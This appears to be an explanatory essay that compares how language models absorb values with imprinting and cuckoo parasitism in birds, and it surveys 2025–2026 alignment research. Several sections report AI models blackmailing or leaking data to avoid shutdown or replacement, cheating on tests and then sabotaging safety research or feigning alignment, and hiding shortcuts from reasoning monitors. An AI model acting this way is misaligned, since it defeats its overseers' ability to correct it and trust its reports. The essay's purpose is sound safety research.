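A language model learns to imitate many kinds of writer, from doctors to fraudsters. On one popular account, post-training creates the assistant by drawing on these characters. Early training in values would then affect the assistant only if post-training drew on a character that this early training had changed.

Minder and colleagues tested this by changing the post-training conversations, which were normally written in the same reflective, first-person style as the pretraining notes. When they kept the users' questions but replaced the answers with ordinary ones from public datasets, the notes no longer improved the model's choices in the dilemmas. The model's refusals and its knowledge of the constitution depended much less on this match in style.

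The assistant could also pick up values that never appeared in post-training. The researchers took five articles of the constitution, one at a time, and removed every post-training example that cited that article. On average, the early model still cited the missing article 21% as often as usual, while a model without reflections never cited it.

In Byrnes's sketch of imprinting, a fixed pathway connects reward to what the chick has learned. A language model has no such pathway, so post-training has to make the connection.

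Earlier text can also determine what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different documents, then trained both on identical conversations about cheese, in which the assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie, for instance. One set of documents attributed these preferences to a belief in affordable goods, and the other to a fondness for American things. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The cheese examples were ambiguous, like the coloured gems and lines in the maze experiments, and the documents determined which value each copy learned from them.

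The same method reduced serious misbehaviour in tests where an AI agent learns that its company may replace it and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering someone. Combining the documents with examples of good behaviour cut the rate from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Examples alone, even with written reasoning, reduced it to 48% and 14%. With much more training data, examples with reasoning matched the combination in the second model, so the documents may mainly reduce the amount of training data needed there.

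All of this happened after ordinary pretraining. The documents had to come before the examples, but they did not have to come at the start of the model's training.

### The model-raising proposal

Minder's experiment grew out of a more ambitious idea from Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025). In their essay *From Model Training to Model Raising*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in February 2026, they argue that developers add values too late for a model to absorb them deeply. They propose rewriting the whole pretraining corpus as the experience of a single "I". The model would read an account of someone sitting down with *Moby Dick* instead of the bare text. It would also take part in scripted conversations, such as one with a grandfather about kindness, and move from simple ideas to hard moral problems. Values would be present from the first token, making them difficult to separate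 from knowledge.

The essay contains no experiments. Minder and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the essay, later tested some of its ideas, and their results support writing reflections in the first person. When the smaller model was trained on third-person reflections, its answers about the constitution were close to those of a model trained without reflections. Minder and colleagues did not rewrite the whole corpus or order it by difficulty.

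Nobody could rewrite that much text by hand, so Aydin and colleagues would have an existing model do it. They accept that people can trick today's models into misbehaving, but argue that this hardly matters when nobody is trying to trick the model doing the rewriting. This argument addresses attacks, but not the rewriting model's own consistent mistakes. A model trained on the rewritten text would have no way to recognize those mistakes, just as a chick whose inborn detector responds to ducks as well as hens can't tell that a duck is the wrong target. The mistakes would also be hard to correct later, because the proposal is designed to make what the model learns hard to undo.

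*Formal Raising* (2026) objects that the proposal leaves open how anyone could check what values a model had absorbed. It recommends giving the model explicit rules that people can verify.

### Results from frontier laboratories

Changing the start of pretraining means training a new model from scratch, so the largest developers have mostly tried teaching values after pretraining, with differing results.

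OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test of Tice and colleagues' documents. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models, on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. They then trained it to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. On Tice's questions, the documents about well-behaved AIs still led to better answers than the others, though the difference was smaller than in the original study. In most tests based on realistic conversations, it no longer mattered which kind of document the model had been trained on. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly from those of a model trained on neither kind.

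Anthropic had more success with its assistant, Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used a fictional test in which an AI can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was aimed at the test. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses reward.

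Two differences may explain why the laboratories got different results. First, Anthropic's documents explained the reasons for good behaviour and described one particular character in detail, while OpenAI's described what various fictional AIs did. Second, Anthropic's later training rewarded harmlessness, which could reinforce the earlier lesson, while OpenAI's rewarded only correct reasoning.

Kutasov and colleagues found other evidence that reasons matter. Training Claude on examples in which an assistant declined to misbehave in similar situations reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%. They also found that Claude behaved worse in a test that gave the AI a different name. Its values seem partly tied to the character called Claude, much as Minder's reflections helped only when post-training connected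 them to the assistant.

### Later training wears values away

Developers rarely stop training a model once it behaves well, and customers often train it further for their own purposes. This extra training, called fine-tuning, tests whether the model's values last.

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) studied how well models retain what they learn. They pretrained small models on general text, then trained them on text about music, and finally on chemistry. For some models, the pretraining data also included part of the music text. Right after the music stage, these models were no better at music than the others, but they forgot less of it after training on chemistry. When the total amount of music text was held fixed, splitting it between pretraining and the music stage worked best. Similarly, extra time with an object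 can make a chick's preference more durable without raising its preference score.

The experiment concerned knowledge and skills, but Minder and colleagues ran a version of it on values. They fine-tuned their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples unrelated to ethics. Every model then did worse on the dilemmas and the constitution, although the early models stayed ahead. Refusals weakened more, with compliance on one set of direct harmful requests rising from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry training kept compliance at about 2% and prevented most of the damage to the models' values.

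A value that a model learns late from a small amount of text can disappear. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a model on about 3,000 documents that associate good AI assistants with concern for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The documents contained far more text, so the format may not explain the whole difference. According to the abstract, the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated fine-tuning, though the paper's list of contributions describes the improvement as surviving later training.

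Attitudes from pretraining can be harder to change. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined reward models, which developers use to score an assistant's answers during training. Those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about agency, such as achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about communion, such as care for others. The researchers traced both biases to the original pretrained models. A developer who uses such a reward model in place of human judgement may therefore train unintended attitudes into the assistant.

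### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's values. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving harmful advice, while models trained on secure code did not. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and learning to cheat on programming tasks can also cause it.

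*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeats the comparison on a wider range of models and kinds of misbehaviour. Each model's score is the misbehaviour of a copy trained on insecure code minus that of a copy trained on secure code, which cancels out any effect of training on code in general.

One explanation is that the model has already learned what sort of person would secretly plant flaws in someone's software. Training it to plant them would then strengthen that whole character, including its other habits, in place of the good character that post-training had connected to the assistant. The same process can also work in a good direction. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic situations and found improvements that extended well beyond the areas they had trained on and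 persisted under adversarial pressure.

Tice and colleagues tested whether early training on text about well-behaved AIs would protect a model from emergent misalignment, and found that it did not. Pretraining may still affect how far misbehaviour spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used a small artificial world in which each task had two variants, and an alignment stage taught the model the first. The researchers varied how much of the second variant was included in pretraining. This hardly changed how widely misbehaviour spread from an easy task, but for a hard task, more exposure to the second variant raised a measure of the spread from about 0.20 to 0.37.

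A modest amount of late training of this kind can change a language model's behaviour across many subjects, for better or worse. It should have had little effect if language models had a sensitive period for values that closed before then. Language models seem more like the chicks that learned to prefer a second ball but could later return to preferring the first. Tice and colleagues cite research in which language models likewise drifted back towards tendencies from pretraining when they were trained further. If that is common, further training could weaken values that a developer adds only in post-training and bring back tendencies the model picked up from the internet.

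## What happens when someone exploits the cue?

Further training can unintentionally weaken a language model's values. Most of the failures in animals were also accidental. Paved roads attract mayflies, for example, but nobody built them for that purpose. Brood parasites, birds that lay their eggs in other birds' nests, are an exception because they can reproduce only if other birds care for young that aren't their own.

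The common cuckoo exploits location as a cue. A parent bird cannot detect whether a chick carries its genes, so it feeds whatever begs in its own nest. Where there are no parasites, this cue's validity is close to 1. *Three sympatric host nestlings eavesdrop on cuckoo nestling distress calls* reports that researchers have seen the common cuckoo use 276 host species, and describes how the young cuckoo pushes the host's eggs or chicks out of the nest. At a week old, the young cuckoo can beg as loudly as a whole brood.

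Suppose that 10 of 1,000 nests contain a cuckoo, so the cue is right in 99% of nests. Cuckoos that fool their hosts leave more cuckoos, and if their descendants take over 200 nests, the cue is right in only 80%. The cue has become less reliable because the hosts relied on it. Mayflies that land on a road don't have this effect, because their mistake doesn't create more roads.

### Learning to recognise eggs

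Many hosts defend themselves by removing eggs that look wrong. To do this, a bird needs some idea of what its own eggs look like, which it may learn when it first breeds, much as a chick learns its mother's features. *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* reports that first-time breeders accept foreign eggs and that older birds refine their judgement while laying. This could help explain why many host species reject only some cuckoo eggs. *Rejection of cuckoo eggs in relation to host age* (Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi, 1992) suggests that partial rejection might be a stable balance rather than a sign that hosts are still evolving a defence. A bird that is unsure what its eggs look like may do better to keep an odd one than to risk throwing out its own.

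Learning cannot be the whole explanation. First-year breeders of many species already reject foreign eggs, and studies have typically found no effect of a female's age (reviewed in Grim, 2011, *Ejecting chick cheats*).

In response, cuckoos have evolved eggs that look more like their hosts' eggs. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* reports that hosts of the cuckoos with the most convincing eggs reject 60–100% of foreign eggs, while hosts of cuckoos with less convincing eggs reject 0–40%. We would expect this if careful hosts and convincing eggs each favoured the evolution of the other.

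### Why learning to recognise chicks could be ruinous

Some birds that throw out a slightly odd egg will still feed a huge cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their own young. In 1993, the biologist Arnon Lotem proposed an explanation based on what a bird would learn from its first nest. If that nest contains a cuckoo egg, the bird sees it alongside its own eggs and learns to accept both. But a cuckoo chick is soon alone in the nest, so a bird that learned to recognise chicks in the same way would learn only the cuckoo and would reject its own young for the rest of its life.

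Invented numbers can illustrate the losses. Suppose cuckoos lay in 20% of nests. A pair raises four young from a nest without a cuckoo and none from a nest where a cuckoo hatches. If the parents remove the cuckoo's egg in time, they raise three. If they abandon a cuckoo chick, their own brood is already dead, but they sometimes have time to nest again, which adds half a chick on average. The table shows the average number of young from each later nest.

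| What the bird does | If its first nest had no cuckoo (80%) | If its first nest had a cuckoo (20%) | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Learns the eggs in its first nest | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.68 |
| Learns the chicks in its first nest | 3.3 | 0 | 2.64 |

Learning to recognize eggs helps most host birds, and those that first learn from a parasitized nest are no worse off than if they accepted every egg. Learning to recognize chicks helps most hosts only very slightly, but birds that first learn from a parasitized nest end up with no descendants.

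In this simple version, it makes no difference how common cuckoos are. Let q be the share of nests with a cuckoo, W the value of a normal brood, and g the gain from abandoning a cuckoo chick. A bird learns the right chicks with probability 1 − q and benefits in a share q of its later nests. It learns the wrong chick with probability q and loses a brood in a share 1 − q of them. Learning therefore pays only if

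(1 − q) × q × g > q × (1 − q) × W, which is the same as g > W.

Abandoning a cuckoo would have to benefit the host more than raising an entire brood of its own, which is very unlikely once the cuckoo has destroyed the host's eggs.

The danger disappears if the parasite grows up beside the host's own chicks, because the parents then learn to recognise both. Lotem noted that most known cases of chick recognition came from species whose chicks share the nest with the parasite. The appearance of parasitic chicks fits the same pattern. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* reports that young *Vidua* finches, which share the nest with their hosts' chicks, mimic the patterns and colours of those chicks' mouths, while the common cuckoo chick, which is alone in its nest, has a mouth much brighter and redder than those of the chicks it replaces.

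### Hosts that do reject foreign chicks

For decades, most biologists believed that hosts almost never reject a parasite's chick, but Grim argues that few had looked carefully. Many studies ended before the chick left the nest, and researchers compared the chicks' appearance by eye, although birds see colours differently from humans.

Two later studies of *Gerygone* warblers in Australia recorded parents picking up live bronze-cuckoo chicks and throwing them out of the nest. In one study, the parents did this almost as soon as the cuckoo hatched, which saved their own brood, and they made no mistakes. In the other, they sometimes threw out their own chicks, though both samples were small. The cuckoos hatched shortly after the hosts' young, so the parents could in principle have learned from their own chicks first, but Grim thinks this is unlikely because they had so little time with them.

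These warblers do not contradict Lotem's calculation, which assumes that recognition is learned. A bird born able to recognise its chicks cannot learn the wrong ones from its first brood. Grim also points out that warblers of this kind usually accept cuckoo eggs, perhaps because the dark eggs are hard to see in their covered nests. Selection can favour recognising cuckoo chicks only if some cuckoo eggs stay in the nest long enough to hatch.

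Parents might tell chicks apart by appearance, calls, smell or movements, but researchers know little about which of these they use. Some hosts may not need to recognise the chick, because they could respond instead to the number of chicks in the nest, how much food the brood demands, or how long it needs care. A parent that stopped feeding after the normal number of days would desert a slow-growing cuckoo without knowing what a cuckoo looks like. To get past this defence, cuckoos would have to evolve faster growth, which is probably harder than evolving a different mouth colour. When Grim wrote, only one study had tested a cue of this kind by experiment.

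### A learner that fakes its own cue

A cuckoo exploits a cue used by another animal, its host, but a learner can also exploit the cue that trains it. A chick has little to gain by doing so, because if it could trigger the feeling of being near its mother while she was away, it would still be cold and in danger. Natural selection would remove the ability.

By contrast, if a system finds a way to earn a high score without doing the task, training on reward makes that behaviour more common, just as it would for doing the task properly. Researchers call this reward hacking. The reward itself is wrong in these cases, whereas it was correct for the mouse that ran to the corner of the maze.

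A definition of reward hacking has to distinguish a reasonable proxy that failed from one that was never reasonable. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) does this by comparing the proxy with the true reward under a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. In its main example, a traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true aim is to reduce everyone's total travel time, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys.

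A reward is a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is above zero in the situations and actions that the base policy produces:

r = average under the base policy of [(proxy − mean proxy) / σ_proxy] × [(true − mean true) / σ_true]

Here σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely a reward varies. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the simulation, the self-driving cars learned to block the slip road. Traffic on the highway then moved freely and average speed rose, while the cars on the slip road waited indefinitely.

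### How optimization breaks the correlation

An invented version of the traffic problem shows why a good correlation did not prevent this.

| | Slow traffic | Free-flowing traffic | Blocked slip road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the time under normal driving | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | −10 |

Under normal driving, the correlation between the proxy and true rewards is 0.78, because the slip road is blocked too rarely to reduce it much. But a system that maximizes the proxy will block the slip road all the time. This raises the average proxy reward from 0.5 to 2 and lowers the average true reward from 0.49 to −10. The mayfly that flew to the strongest source of polarized light made a similar mistake, but a trained system can also create the extreme case, much as cuckoos evolved eggs that better fool their hosts.

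Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. It depends on how far the new policy departs from the base policy, measured by a quantity called the chi-squared divergence, or χ². To calculate it, divide how often the new policy produces each situation and action by how often the base policy does, average this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, and subtract 1. The result is

gain in true reward / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

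Normal drivers keep traffic flowing half the time, so χ² is about 1 for a policy that always does so. The formula guarantees that this policy raises the true reward by at least 0.47 standard deviations, and the actual rise is 0.85. For the policy that always blocks the slip road, χ² is 999. The formula allows the true reward to fall by up to 21.8 standard deviations, and it actually falls by 17.5. If normal drivers never blocked the slip road, the theorem would not apply.

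A developer can use this result by subtracting a penalty from the proxy reward when the policy departs from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues' theory sets the penalty at σ_proxy × √(1 − r²) × √χ², so the penalty is smaller for a better proxy. They tested this method in several simulations. Higher numbers in the table are better, and each row has its own scale.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy reward alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
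|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Managing a pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Giving insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Training a chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Optimizing the proxy alone did worse than the base policy every time, but adding the penalty made the results better than the base policy's in each case. The improvement was small in the pandemic task, because a system that has to stay close to ordinary behaviour can't find a much better policy.

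Chatbot developers already use a similar penalty, but it usually compares the probability of each action instead of the situations that result. In the insulin simulation, penalizing changes in actions failed to improve on the base policy. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time was close to the base policy by that measure, even though the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but not for an agent that takes many steps.

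The results are somewhat flattering to the method because the table uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the strength that way. In the chatbot task, even the "true" reward was a larger model's score, and the researchers did not train on it because they found that enough optimization could exploit it too.

### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

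Language models can learn to cheat on programming tasks when the automatic tests accept a solution that doesn't work. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that models which learned to cheat also pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case.

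The third remedy, inoculation prompting, gives the model permission to cheat during training. It may work because the model is then following instructions when it cheats, so training is less likely to strengthen the character of someone who cheats in secret. The model still learns to cheat, but the habit doesn't spread to other behaviour.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the problem and this remedy with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so cheating earned more reward than a correct solution. They then checked whether it would deceive users, blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, or frame a colleague for misconduct. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Models trained with the inoculation prompt misbehaved about as much as the models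 that never learned to cheat.

Inoculation prompting does not always work. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a replication at the UK AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit from it in the models tested, according to Jose and Stastny.

Jose and Stastny also tested whether developers could protect a model in advance against training they do not control. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model came to describe cheating favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than a model that had never read the documents. Overall misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs with the documents, and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five without.

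Documents could still shape what the model learned later if they did not contradict an existing association. When another set of documents linked cheating with judging actions by their consequences, the model that learned to cheat also gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can add a new association more easily than they can override one from pretraining, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and a larger or better-designed set of documents might do more. Even so, a developer who had only asked the model what it thought of cheating would have expected the documents to work.

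### When a penalty hides the evidence

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the safety company Gray Swan tested AI agents in 25 scenarios across 11 environments. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) also covers the drop in cheating among the two companies' newest models.

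The low rates show that training on reward does not have to produce frequent cheating. But test designers can count only the cheating they know how to detect. One way to detect it is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and that reasoning is itself a proxy cue for what the model is doing.

Google saw this cue become less reliable when training acted on it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any released model, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, so anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have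 thought the penalty was working.

But signs of cheating in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

The cue's validity, meaning how often a model that mentions a shortcut really takes one, may hardly have changed. But the model more often took shortcuts without mentioning them, and validity doesn't count those misses. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. This doesn't show that the model intended to hide anything, since training would favour silence about shortcuts even if the model had no such aim. Google cites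 this result as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.
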